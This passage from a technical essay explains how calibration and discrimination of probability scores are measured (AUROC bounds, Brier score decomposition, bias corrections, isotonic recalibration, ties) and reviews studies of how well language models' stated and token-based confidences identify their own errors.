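For calibrated predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean absolute difference is 1/3 and the base rate is 1/2. The formula gives an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.833. Cook attributes this limit to a 1992 paper by George Diamond and uses it to argue that medical researchers expect too much of AUROC. A model for the ten-year risk of heart disease may be as good as possible and still have an AUROC well below 1.

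The limit of 5/6 applies only to evenly spread risks. Other calibrated scores can exceed it, as Score B does, and one that identifies every error has an AUROC of 1. With a base rate of 0.10, evenly spread risks can range at most from 0 to 0.20, so their limit is 0.685. Cook, following Mitchell Gail and Ruth Pfeiffer, calculates the limit for several other distributions of risk. Three populations with an average risk of 10 percent have limits of 0.63, 0.76 and nearly 1, depending on how much the risks vary. For a population like that of the Women's Health Study, with an average risk of 2.5 percent and one woman in a hundred above 23 percent, the limit is 0.89.

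Cook describes this as a trade-off between calibration and discrimination. That description seems misleading if it suggests that giving up calibration would improve AUROC.

Giving up calibration would not raise the limit on AUROC, because the true risks set that limit. Ranking people by their true risk, given everything the model can observe, yields the highest AUROC possible with that information. Gasparini and Sacchetto (2020), in *On the definition of a concentration function relevant to the ROC curve*, trace this to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic theorem of statistics. The timid forecaster above gave up calibration, and its AUROC stayed at exactly 5/6.

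Cook also complains that AUROC barely changes when a model gains useful information. Adding HDL cholesterol to a model of women's heart risk raised its AUROC only from 0.77 to 0.78. Yet about a third of the women with a predicted risk between 5 and 20 percent moved to another risk category, and the new category was more accurate for all but 6 of the 1,920 women who moved.

Stern answers this kind of complaint by arguing that a new risk factor has no clinical benefit unless it widens the distribution of predicted risks. For calibrated models, this is correct across the whole population, because the average loss from acting on a calibrated score depends only on how its values are distributed. In Cook's data, predicted risk rose for some women and fell for others, so thousands of individual changes could add up to a small overall widening.

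But Stern also treats AUROC as the measure of that widening, and this works only for distributions of similar shape. Stern (2023), in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, finds that for several smooth distributions

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \frac12 + 0.28\,\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

as long as AUROC is below about 0.75. Evenly spread risks have a slope of 0.289, and no other shape can have a steeper one. The Brier score of a calibrated model, UNC minus the variance, does not depend on the shape. Scores B and D are far from smooth, and the approximation fails badly for them. It gives about 1.00 for B and 1.01, an impossible value, for D.

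### Why D has more resolution but a lower AUROC

Score D has a slightly higher resolution than B and a much lower AUROC. Both scores are calibrated, so the two formulas show where the difference comes from:

| | Score B | Score D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two random outputs have different values | 0.32 | 0.077 |
| Size of the difference | 0.40 | 0.833 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.128 | 0.064 |
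| Half the mean squared difference (RES) | 0.0256 | 0.0267 |
| AUROC | 0.856 | 0.678 |

The predictions for two random outputs differ about four times as often under B as under D, but when they differ, the difference is about twice as large under D. AUROC depends on the absolute difference, so it is clearly higher for B. Resolution depends on the squared difference, which is more than four times as large under D, so it is slightly higher for D. The gap between the average prediction for wrong outputs and for right ones is also larger under D (0.296 against 0.284). Stern shows that for any calibrated score this gap equals the variance divided by $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is RES/UNC.

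A more extreme case is a score that identifies 31 of the 1,000 errors with certainty and gives every other output the same value, 0.097. Its RES is 0.0025 and its AUROC is only about 0.52. Evenly spread calibrated predictions with the same base rate and RES have an AUROC of 0.66.

The ROC curves of B and D cross at a false alarm rate of about 6 percent. At a rate of 0.4 percent, D catches 36 percent of the errors and B about 3 percent. (B's curve is a straight line there, which corresponds to flagging a random part of its riskier group.) At a rate of 12.9 percent, B catches 84 percent and D about 44 percent.

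A *Murphy curve* plots the average loss of somebody who acts on a forecast against the relative cost of a false alarm. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the Murphy curves of two calibrated forecasts cross exactly as often as their ROC curves. In the earlier example of checking outputs, B had the lower average loss when a check cost less than 0.30 times as much as an undetected error, and D had the lower average loss above that, so their Murphy curves also cross once.

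If two calibrated scores have ROC curves that don't cross, AUROC and resolution must rank the scores the same way. They often do so even when the curves cross. For one set of contest forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues found a strong association between AUROC and the resolution part of the Brier score, but only a weak one between AUROC and the Brier score itself.

### Hand's objection

When two ROC curves cross, which score is better depends on the cost of a check, so any single-number summary has to average over possible costs. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, objected that AUROC averages over them differently for each classifier.

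Suppose again that an undetected error costs 1 and a check costs $c$. Let the loss be the average cost per output beyond what somebody would pay who checked exactly the wrong outputs. A false alarm then adds $c$ to the total, and a missed error adds $1-c$. Now draw $c$ at random from the score's own list of values. Take two outputs with calibrated values $a<b$. If $c=a$, a user checks the output with value $b$, and the expected loss from a false alarm is $a(1-b)$. If $c=b$, the user does not check the output with value $a$, and the expected loss from a miss is also $a(1-b)$. This is the probability that the output with the lower value is wrong and the other right, in other words that the score has misordered the pair. Adding up all pairs, with ties counting half, gives

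$$\text{average loss} = 2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC}).$$

So a higher AUROC means a lower average loss, but the costs used in that average depend on the score being evaluated. For B, the formula sets the cost of a check at 0.02 with probability 0.8 and 0.42 with probability 0.2. For D, it sets the cost at 0.067 with probability 0.96 and 0.90 with probability 0.04. The cost of a check surely depends on who does the checking, not on which score they use.

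Using the same costs for every score changes the comparison:

| Where the costs of a check come from | Loss with A | Loss with B | Loss with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's values | **0.090** | 0.026 | 0.058 |
| B's values | 0.026 | **0.026** | 0.022 |
| D's values | 0.058 | 0.022 | **0.058** |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.0450 | 0.0322 | 0.0317 |

Comparing AUROCs means comparing the bold numbers, each from a different row. With B's costs, D is better than B, and even A, which has no information about individual outputs, does as well as B. With D's costs, B is far better than D. The last row contains half of each Brier score, so comparing Brier scores treats every cost between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

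Flores and colleagues restate the objection in terms of base rates. They interpret a calibrated classifier's AUROC as its accuracy averaged over a range of base rates. The classifier's scores determine that range, so two models' accuracies are averaged over different ranges.

Hand's alternative, the *H measure*, uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier. Hand suggested a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Flores and colleagues think most clinicians would struggle to choose its parameters, so they let the user state the lowest and highest plausible base rates instead.

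*A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, by Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, defended AUROC. Hand had assumed that users pick the best threshold for each cost. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) explains that averaging over thresholds instead, with all costs equally likely, gives a linear function of AUROC. Flach called this way of choosing thresholds "rate-driven" in a talk announced by UCL ELLIS (2014).

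Suppose, for example, that a team flags some share of the outputs, starting with the highest predicted error probabilities. Every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and so is every cost, independently of the share. The average loss is then

$$\frac14 - \pi(1-\pi)\Big(\text{AUROC}-\frac12\Big).$$

This formula depends on the classifier only through AUROC, so the comparison is fair. Its value is 0.218 for B and 0.234 for D.

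Both calculations are correct, so the dispute is about how people use scores. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) limits the charge of incoherence to cases where the decision about an object depends only on its own score and a threshold. Some teams instead flag a fixed share of outputs, for instance because their reviewers have time for only so many a day. This breaks the condition, because whether such a team flags one output depends on the scores of the others.

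But it is hard to imagine a team whose capacity is equally likely to be anything from no outputs to all of them, whatever a check costs. Because such a team ignores the cost, its loss with B is nearly seven times the 0.032 in the table. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) sensibly recommend choosing the method of setting thresholds according to what one knows about the costs and base rate, and then comparing the expected losses.

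### The Gini index

Economists measure inequality of income with the *Gini index*, which is the mean absolute difference between two random incomes divided by twice the average income. Insurers apply it to predicted claims. For a calibrated error score it is

$$\text{Gini}=\frac{E|S-S'|}{2\pi}=(1-\pi)(2\,\text{AUROC}-1),$$

so on a fixed set of outputs it ranks calibrated scores exactly as AUROC does. It is 0.64 for B and 0.32 for D. Confusingly, many papers, including Byrne's, use "Gini" for $2\,\text{AUROC}-1$ without the factor $1-\pi$, which would make it 0.711 for B.

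Delong and Wüthrich extend Hand's objection to predictions of any non-negative quantity. They split the Gini index of a calibrated prediction into two parts. One is Murphy's resolution term for a particular penalty, and the other is half the average distance between the predictions and the overall mean, with both divided by that mean. The trouble is that the distribution of the predictions determines the penalty in the first part, so two predictions again face different penalties. (In their version for yes-or-no outcomes, the last step equates the two kinds of Gini index and so loses a factor of $1-\pi$. With the factor restored, their loss is the $2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC})$ derived above.)

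They also construct two calibrated predictions that the Gini index and Murphy's term rank differently. Both have an average of 10. The first has a variance of 335 and a Gini index of 0.21, and the second has a variance of 43 and a Gini index of 0.26. Under squared error, the first has almost eight times the resolution, mostly because of a few very large predictions. The two measures disagree in the same way as they did for B and D, but on a larger scale.

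Delong and Wüthrich conclude that Murphy's term is preferable to the Gini index. Their argument shows that a fair comparison must use the same penalty for every prediction, but it doesn't establish which penalty to use. For B and D, which score ranks higher depends on that choice.

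## Measuring the components on a finite test set

Murphy's identity is exact for any set of checked outputs. But a developer usually checks only a sample, say 200 outputs, and wants to know how the score will perform on everything the component produces. The sample's REL and RES estimate the long-run values, and both tend to be too high.

The worst case occurs when all 200 outputs have different predicted error probabilities. Each output is then its own group, with an observed error rate of 0 or 1. The identity still holds, but REL equals the whole Brier score and RES equals UNC, its maximum, even if the predictions were generated at random.

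### Bins and the terms they leave out

The usual remedy is to sort the values into bins, as for ECE, and to use each bin's average as $p_k$. The three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. Inside a bin, the mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. That variance depends partly on the spread of the stated values and on their covariance with the outcomes, which are both zero when a group has only one value. Stephenson and colleagues therefore add two within-bin terms:

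$$\text{Brier} = \text{REL}-\text{RES}+\text{UNC}+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\operatorname{Var}_k(S)-2\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\operatorname{Cov}_k(S,Y),$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_k$ and $\operatorname{Cov}_k$ use only the outputs in bin $k$.

Suppose someone measures score B with two bins, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. Both of B's values fall into the first bin, where the average prediction and the error rate are both 0.10. REL and RES are therefore 0, and the three terms give a Brier score of 0.0900 instead of the actual 0.0644. Adding the variance of the predictions within the bin (0.0256) and subtracting twice their covariance with the outcomes (0.0512) recovers 0.0644. Siegert explains that binning replaces the stated values with bin averages, and the three terms describe those averages. Here binning changes every prediction to 0.10, which makes score B identical to score A.

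Stephenson and colleagues tried different numbers of bins on 4,928 forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with a single bin the three terms added up to UNC, which was 0.25. The within-bin terms were still substantial with five bins.

They suggest including the two extra terms in RES and calling the result *generalised resolution*. In the Pacific data it varied much less with the number of bins than RES did, and for score B with all values in one bin it gives the correct 0.0256. It is this accurate only if the stated values inside a bin differ by as much as the error rates do. Score C has the same groups as B, so its resolution should also be 0.0256, but with both values in one bin its generalised resolution is only 0.0059. Siegert's method of score differences includes the extra terms in REL instead. With enough bins the choice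 hardly matters. For example, Siegert used ten bins for ten years of daily forecasts of unusually warm days in Dresden, and the three terms added up to 0.0875, against a Brier score of 0.0868.

### Resolution from pure chance

More bins make the within-bin terms smaller, but they also leave fewer outputs in each bin. Suppose a score is uninformative, so that an output is wrong with probability π whichever bin it is in. The true resolution is 0. In a sample, however, the error rate of a bin with $n_k$ outputs varies around π with variance $\pi(1-\pi)/n_k$. Multiplied by the bin's weight, $n_k/n$, this adds $\pi(1-\pi)/n$ for each of the $K$ bins. RES measures distances from the sample's own error rate instead of from π, which removes one of these $K$ contributions:

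$$E[\text{RES}]=\frac{(K-1)\,\pi(1-\pi)}{n}.$$

With ten bins, 200 outputs and a base rate of 0.10, this is 9 × 0.09/200, or about 0.004. With 50 bins it is 0.022, nearly as large as score B's true resolution. With ten bins and all 10,000 outputs it is less than 0.0001.

Chance inflates REL too. If the uninformative score's values are all almost exactly 0.10, it is calibrated, but its expected REL with ten bins is 10 × 0.09/200, or 0.0045. UNC is too low by 0.00045 on average. The biases in REL, RES and UNC cancel, so the Brier score has no such bias.

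ECE has the same problem. With 20 outputs in each of ten bins, the observed error rate in a bin differs from the true rate of 0.10 by 0.051 on average, so a perfectly calibrated score would typically have an ECE of about 0.05. AUROC is better in this respect because an uninformative score averages 0.5 in samples of any size, but it is still noisy. With 20 wrong outputs and 180 right ones, its standard deviation is about 0.07, so an uninformative score could easily have an AUROC of 0.6.

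Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that on average the standard formulas overestimate REL and underestimate UNC, and that they can overestimate or underestimate RES. For example, they underestimate RES when a score perfectly separates wrong outputs from right ones, because the RES estimate then equals the UNC estimate in every sample.

### The Ferro–Fricker correction

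Ferro and Fricker estimate the bias from the sample and subtract it. Let $\bar r$ be the error rate of the whole sample, and define

$$V=\frac1n\sum_{k:\,n_k>1}\frac{n_k}{n_k-1}\,r_k(1-r_k),\qquad U=\frac{\bar r(1-\bar r)}{n-1}.$$

The corrected terms are

$$\text{REL}'=\text{REL}-V,\qquad \text{RES}'=\text{RES}-V+U,\qquad \text{UNC}'=\text{UNC}+U.$$

$V$ estimates how much of REL comes from chance variation in the bins' error rates. The corrections cancel in REL − RES + UNC, so the total does not change.

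Suppose the uninformative score's ten bins of 20 outputs contain 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 errors. REL and RES are then both 0.0040. $V$ is 0.0045 and $U$ is 0.0005, so the corrected RES is −0.0001, close to the true value of 0. The corrected REL is −0.0005. The true values of REL and RES can't be negative, so Siegert proposes moving both from their original values towards the corrected ones and stopping when either reaches its limit. Here that gives a REL of 0 and a RES of 0.0004.

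Ferro and Fricker prove that no correction can remove the bias completely. Their own correction also has to skip bins with a single output, because a variance can't be estimated from one outcome. It therefore doesn't help when every output has its own bin.

Siegert tested the correction on the artificial forecaster described earlier, which forecasts 1 whenever the true probability is 0.55. In 100 simulated samples of 250 forecasts, the measured REL and RES were both too high by 0.003 on average. The correction changed the average errors to −0.001 for REL and −0.0003 for RES. But the standard deviations across samples were 0.012 for REL and 0.008 for RES, so chance mattered more than bias in any one sample. Error bars are therefore worth reporting as well as the correction, and Siegert derives approximate formulas for them. In the Dresden data, the correction lowered REL from 0.0009 to 0.0004,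 with a standard error of 0.0005, and left RES at 0.054.

*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (Bröcker, 2011) examines what the bias means for recalibration. UNC − RES should be the Brier score that recalibration could achieve, but the sample estimate is biased low because it uses the same outcomes to set the recalibrated values and to test them. In the ten-bin example, replacing 0.10 with each bin's observed error rate appears to improve the Brier score from 0.0900 to 0.0860. On new outputs, using those error rates would give a score of 0.0940, which is worse than keeping 0.10.

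### Letting the data choose the bins

The Ferro–Fricker correction still leaves the choice of bins to the user. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2020) show three reliability diagrams for the same 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. The diagrams use 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and look very different.

The paper's alternative, called CORP, chooses the bins automatically. (The letters stand for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based.) It recalibrates the predictions by isotonic regression, using the *pool-adjacent-violators* (PAV) algorithm:

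1. Sort the outputs by predicted error probability. Each distinct value starts as its own block, with its observed error rate.
2. If a block has a higher error rate than the next one, merge the two and use their pooled error rate.
3. Repeat until the error rates never fall from one block to the next. Each output's recalibrated value is the error rate of its final block.

Here is the algorithm applied to six outputs, of which the second, fifth and sixth are wrong:

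| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted error probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first merger | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the second merger | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The second output is wrong and the third is right, so their error rates are out of order and the algorithm merges them. Their pooled rate of 1/2 is still higher than the fourth output's rate of 0, so the algorithm adds the fourth to the group.

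CORP then takes differences between Brier scores, as Siegert does. The original predictions score 0.1904, the recalibrated predictions score 0.1111, and a constant forecast of the base rate, one half, scores 0.2500. The miscalibration term, MCB, is 0.1904 − 0.1111, or 0.0793. The discrimination term, DSC, is 0.2500 − 0.1111, or 0.1389. UNC is 0.2500. With a separate group for each output, Murphy's formulas would have given a REL of 0.1904 and a RES of 0.2500.

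The three CORP terms always add up exactly, and MCB and DSC are never negative. No non-decreasing recalibration of the same outputs scores better than CORP's under any proper scoring rule. In simulations, the recalibrated values were closer to the true probabilities than the error rates from ordinary bins at every sample size tested.

MCB and DSC equal Murphy's REL and RES if the groups' observed error rates never fall as the stated value rises. This holds for scores A to D but not for E. Isotonic regression turns E into score A, so E's DSC is 0, whereas its RES is 0.0256. A score therefore gets no DSC for separating the outputs in the wrong direction, and most users probably want this behaviour.

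### The ROC curve after recalibration

The six original predictions have an AUROC of 7/9 (0.778), and the recalibrated ones have 8/9 (0.889). AUROC rises because PAV turns misordered pairs into ties, and each tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

Each block of outputs is a straight segment on the ROC curve. The segment rises by the block's share of all wrong outputs and moves right by its share of all correct outputs, so its slope is proportional to the odds of an error in the block. The curve starts with the highest predictions. If the error rate falls from each block to the next, each segment is flatter than the one before and the curve is concave. If a later block has a higher error rate than an earlier one, the curve bends upward somewhere between them.

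In the example, the fourth and third outputs are right, so the curve runs horizontally from (0, 2/3) to (2/3, 2/3). The second output is wrong, so the curve rises vertically to (2/3, 1). PAV merges these three outputs, which replaces the resulting dent with a straight line from (0, 2/3) to (2/3, 1). It keeps merging until no dents are left. The result is the lowest concave curve that is never below the original, usually called the *ROC convex hull*.

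Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting this version because, they argue, dents mix a failure of monotonicity into a comparison of discrimination. But many dents in a small sample arise by chance, and the hull removes those too. The area under the hull is never smaller than the original AUROC or 0.5, so an uninformative score will on average appear to have some discrimination.

### Four forecasters of solar flares

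The REL and RES values given earlier for solar-flare forecasts are CORP's MCB and DSC. They come from day-ahead forecasts for 577 days in 2016 and 2017. Flares of the forecast class or above occurred on 30.3 percent of those days, so UNC is 0.211.

| Forecaster | MCB | DSC | Brier score | UNC − DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.144 | 0.138 |
| SIDC (Royal Observatory of Belgium) | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.172 | 0.158 |
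| ASSA (Korean Space Weather Agency) | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.184 | 0.176 |
| MCSTAT (Trinity College Dublin) | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.193 | 0.159 |

NOAA is best in every column. ASSA, which discriminates least, has a better Brier score than MCSTAT only because MCSTAT is so poorly calibrated. The last column is the Brier score after recalibration, where MCSTAT is well ahead of ASSA and level with SIDC. A user who can recalibrate the forecasts should therefore prefer MCSTAT to ASSA, and one who must use them as issued may prefer ASSA. (The recalibrated scores are somewhat optimistic, for Bröcker's reason.)

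To judge whether an MCB of 0.006 reflects real miscalibration or chance, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw *consistency bands*. They repeatedly simulate outcomes as if the stated probabilities were correct, recalibrate each time, and mark the range that contains 90 percent of the resulting curves. The curves for NOAA and ASSA are mostly inside their bands, so their small MCBs may be due to chance. The method treats the days as independent, so the bands are too narrow if flares come in clusters.

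Chance alone cannot plausibly explain ASSA's DSC. For an uninformative score with $n$ distinct values, the expected DSC under the Brier score is

$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{n}\left(\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right).$$

For 577 days this is about 0.002, compared with ASSA's 0.035. For the sample of 200 component outputs it is also about 0.002, roughly half what ten bins would give. Automatic binning reduces the bias but does not remove it.

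### Testing the components

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) consider isotonic regression too prone to overfitting for significance tests, so in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* they recalibrate by linearly regressing the outcomes on the forecasts. They develop tests of whether two forecasters have equal MCB or equal DSC. Professional forecasters of US inflation usually score better than consumers, but the difference in overall score is typically not significant. The tests found that the two groups differed significantly in discrimination and were similarly calibrated.

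Their other application shows that judging forecasts by calibration alone can favour the worst one. Banks must forecast a loss that an investment should exceed on only 1 percent of days. Three methods were compared on a stock-index future between 2008 and 2022. The crudest used the loss exceeded on 1 percent of the previous 250 trading days. It had the worst score and by far the lowest DSC (0.54, against 1.64 and 1.83), yet it was the only method that passed the calibration test. Banking regulation relies heavily on such tests.

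A straight line has few parameters, which keeps it from overfitting but also lets it miss miscalibration. In the earlier table of three groups, where the implied and observed AUROC match, REL is 0.0016, but the MCB from a straight line is only 0.00003. For a safety-relevant score, it seems wise to look at the isotonic curve as well.

### Ties and sparse confidence values

Language models that state their confidence in words or numbers tend to repeat a few values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on a standard sentiment-classification dataset. More than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95 percent.

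REL and RES are easier to measure when a score takes only a few values, because each value forms its own group and there are no within-bin terms. However, ties complicate measures that use ranking. If a program sorts tied outputs by their position in a file, AUROC can be anywhere from 0.732 to 0.979 for score B and from 0 to 1 for score A. Counting each tie as half, which is equivalent to joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines, gives 0.856 for B and 0.5 for A. This is fair because a team can reach any point on those lines, on average, by flagging a random fraction of a tied group.

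Insurers face the same problem when they compute Gini scores, because models built from decision trees give many customers identical predictions. Brauer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights*, call the handling of ties "surprisingly sensitive" and crucial for choosing between models. They also recommend drawing the Lorenz curve with straight lines, so that the order within a tie doesn't affect the score.

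Straight lines can be very misleading on other curves. Merdjanovska and colleagues study the *accuracy–rejection curve*, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected when a user rejects the least confident answers first. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the user has rejected everything. Score A has only two points on this curve, an accuracy of 0.90 with nothing rejected and the conventional 1 at the end. The straight line between them has an area of 0.95 below it, even though Score A cannot raise accuracy above 0.90, since rejecting outputs at random leaves the error rate unchanged. Calibrated predictions spread evenly from 0 to 0.20 have the same area, with an AUROC of 0.685.

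The remedy that Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend is to draw steps, so that accuracy stays at its old level until the next threshold that the user can actually choose. Score A then gets 0.90. They compared both versions for five ways of obtaining a confidence from Qwen3-32B, averaged over four datasets:

| Source of the confidence | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 | 0.683 |
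| Confidence stated by the model | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, with two candidate answers | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Average of several stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Probability of the label's token | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement among sampled answers falls from first place to last. Four samples can produce only a few agreement levels, so most of its curve is interpolated. Token probabilities take many values, and their result doesn't change.

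Steps slightly understate the accuracy available to a user who rejects a random part of a tied group. For score B, steps give 0.964 and straight lines give 0.980, while random rejection within ties would give 0.971. Steps are still the safer default because they don't include accuracy that nobody can obtain.

Ties also limit which thresholds a user can choose. On the sentiment data, rejecting 23.6 percent of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9 percent on the rest. Reaching 98 percent required moving to the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7 percent. Merdjanovska and colleagues reduced the ties by averaging over the digits that the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, which raised the number of distinct values from eight to 630. Reaching 98 percent then required rejecting only 28.1 percent. Over the four datasets, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the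 main benefit was a finer choice of thresholds.

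## Calibration and discrimination measured in current models

A language model's confidence in an answer can come from several places, and the choice of source can change which model looks more trustworthy. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, measured ECE and AUROC for 80 language models, from open models with 0.6 billion parameters to the leading commercial systems of early 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions on subjects from physics to law. Each response gave three confidences:

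- *Token probabilities.* A model writes in small pieces called tokens and assigns each one a probability. The confidence is the geometric mean of these probabilities over the response.
- *A stated number.* The prompt asks the model for its confidence from 0 to 100.
- *Hedging language.* A second language model reads the response, looks for words such as "probably", and rates how certain it sounds.

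| Source of the confidence | Range of ECE | Range of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.04 to 0.75 | below 0.50 to 0.81 |
| Stated number | 0.03 to 0.78 | about 0.50 to 0.79 |
| Hedging language | 0.02 to 0.46 | 0.60 to 0.79 |

Tao and colleagues found that the correlation between ECE and AUROC was generally low, and close to zero for hedging language. With stated numbers, the best and worst models do tend to be the same on both measures. Models with an AUROC above 0.75 generally have an ECE below 0.22, and those with an AUROC below 0.55 generally have one above 0.45. But there are plenty of disagreements between individual models, and between sources of confidence for the same model. Each cell here gives ECE first and AUROC second:

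| Model | Accuracy | Token probabilities | Stated number | Hedging language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.722 | 0.153 / 0.615 | 0.165 / 0.712 | 0.183 / 0.729 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.074 / 0.684 | 0.176 / 0.748 | 0.166 / 0.748 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.915 | 0.219 / 0.640 | 0.075 / 0.578 | 0.064 / 0.601 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reasoning mode | 0.415 | 0.375 / 0.713 | 0.556 / 0.519 | 0.389 / 0.793 |
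| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 0.880 | 0.048 / 0.761 | 0.025 / 0.778 | 0.015 / 0.762 |

For Llama 3.1 405B, ranking the three sources by ECE gives the opposite order from ranking them by AUROC. With hedging language as the source, Phi-4-reasoning has one of the lowest ECEs in the study and the lowest AUROC, while the tiny Qwen3-0.6B has the highest AUROC and a very high ECE.

The tiny model's success is less impressive than it looks, because the AUROC partly measures how well a badly formatted response predicts a wrong answer. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignore the instructions or leave out any expression of uncertainty. The second model tends to rate such responses as very uncertain, and many of them are wrong. Tao and colleagues also had to drop 17 percent of responses on average, because their program could not extract an answer or a confidence. These exclusions may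 explain why the paper gives Qwen3-235B's accuracy as 67 percent in the text and 88 percent in the table.

### Low ECE through high accuracy

Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, answered 17.5 percent of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.782 when it stated its confidence as a number. GPT-4.1 answered 79.1 percent correctly and had an ECE of 0.176. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 0.957 for Gemma and 0.967 for GPT-4.1. The two models were apparently about equally confident, and GPT-4.1 had the lower ECE because it was right more often.

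The same sum lies between 0.85 and 0.99 for all but a few of the 80 models, so their ECE ranking largely reflects how well they did on the test. A model that still stated 95 percent confidence on harder questions would have a higher ECE, so it is risky to treat a low ECE as evidence that a model can judge its own answers. AUROC doesn't have this particular problem. It is 0.513 for Gemma, hardly better than chance, and 0.748 for GPT-4.1.

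AUROC has the pooling problem instead, because MMLU-Pro mixes easy and hard subjects. Tao and colleagues also calculated AUROC separately for each subject, using hedging language as the measure of confidence. It was over 10 percent higher on average for mathematics, biology, health and physics than for law, philosophy, history and psychology. Differences between subjects don't inflate these figures, but each figure still compares easy questions with hard ones within a subject.

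In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict, from the text of an MMLU-Pro question alone, whether a language model would answer it correctly. Most of the 492 pairs of a language model and a classifier performed close to chance, but a few reached an AUROC of nearly 0.7. That is close to the 0.706 that Tao and colleagues report for GPT-4o's stated confidence, so recognising hard questions could account for a good part of some models' AUROC.

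Pacchiardi and colleagues also used a rescaled Brier score that gives 0 for always predicting the model's average accuracy and 1 for perfect prediction. The best pairs reached about 0.15. Classifiers built with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored lower than logistic regression, and the researchers attribute this to poor calibration.

### Twenty-one classifiers for tables of data

XGBoost and logistic regression also differ in a much larger comparison from May 2026. In *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, Manokhin (2026) ranked 21 classifiers on 30 yes-or-no prediction tasks from fields such as healthcare, finance and marketing. The data were tables of about 500 to 50,000 rows. Five rounds of training and testing per task gave 150 rankings.

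AUROC here measures how well a classifier separates the two outcomes, such as customers who leave and customers who stay, rather than how well its confidence identifies its mistakes. For calibration, Manokhin used Spiegelhalter's Z, which compares the Brier score with its expected value if every stated probability were correct. Z is the difference in standard errors, so an absolute value above 1.96 is statistically significant.

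The mean ranks of seven of the classifiers show how far the two properties can diverge (1 is best and 21 is worst):

| Classifier | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL (a pretrained neural network) | 8.50 | 2.77 |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 7.93 | 4.36 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 16.65 | 9.07 |
| Logistic regression | 7.86 | 15.34 |
| Support vector machine | 3.93 | 16.67 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 16.95 | 17.97 |
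| The base rate every time | 2.07 | 20.53 |

The constant base rate, which is effectively score A, has the best calibration and the worst discrimination. The support vector machine ranks second on calibration and logistic regression fifth, but they rank only 19th and 17th on AUROC. The rank correlation between calibration and AUROC is about 0.15 over all 21 classifiers, or 0.33 without the constant, so good calibration is very weak evidence of good discrimination here.

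Pooling can't explain these results, because Manokhin ranked the classifiers within each task before averaging. But ranks don't show how large the differences are. Manokhin calls well-calibrated classifiers with low AUROC ranks "technically calibrated but practically useless". This is true of the constant but seems too strong for logistic regression, which may be only slightly worse than the top classifiers on many tasks. Manokhin also acknowledges that Z mainly detects predictions that are too high or too low on average. It can miss a classifier that is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another.

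### Coherence

A perfectly calibrated list of confidences can still break the rules of probability. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that confidences should also be *coherent*. For example, confidences in mutually exclusive answers must not add up to more than 1. The paper's benchmark, CoherenceBench, combines tests of such rules with measures of calibration and discrimination.

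In their main experiment, one model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, answered 1,500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset 16 times each. They measured calibration by the root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of REL computed with 20 bins.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the model | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its answer | 0.700 | 0.596 |
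| Share of the 16 answers that agree | 0.251 | 0.825 |

In this comparison, calibration and discrimination improved together. The first two sources nearly always gave confidences close to 1, regardless of how often the answers were wrong. The stated confidences in different answers to the same question were so high that their sum differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

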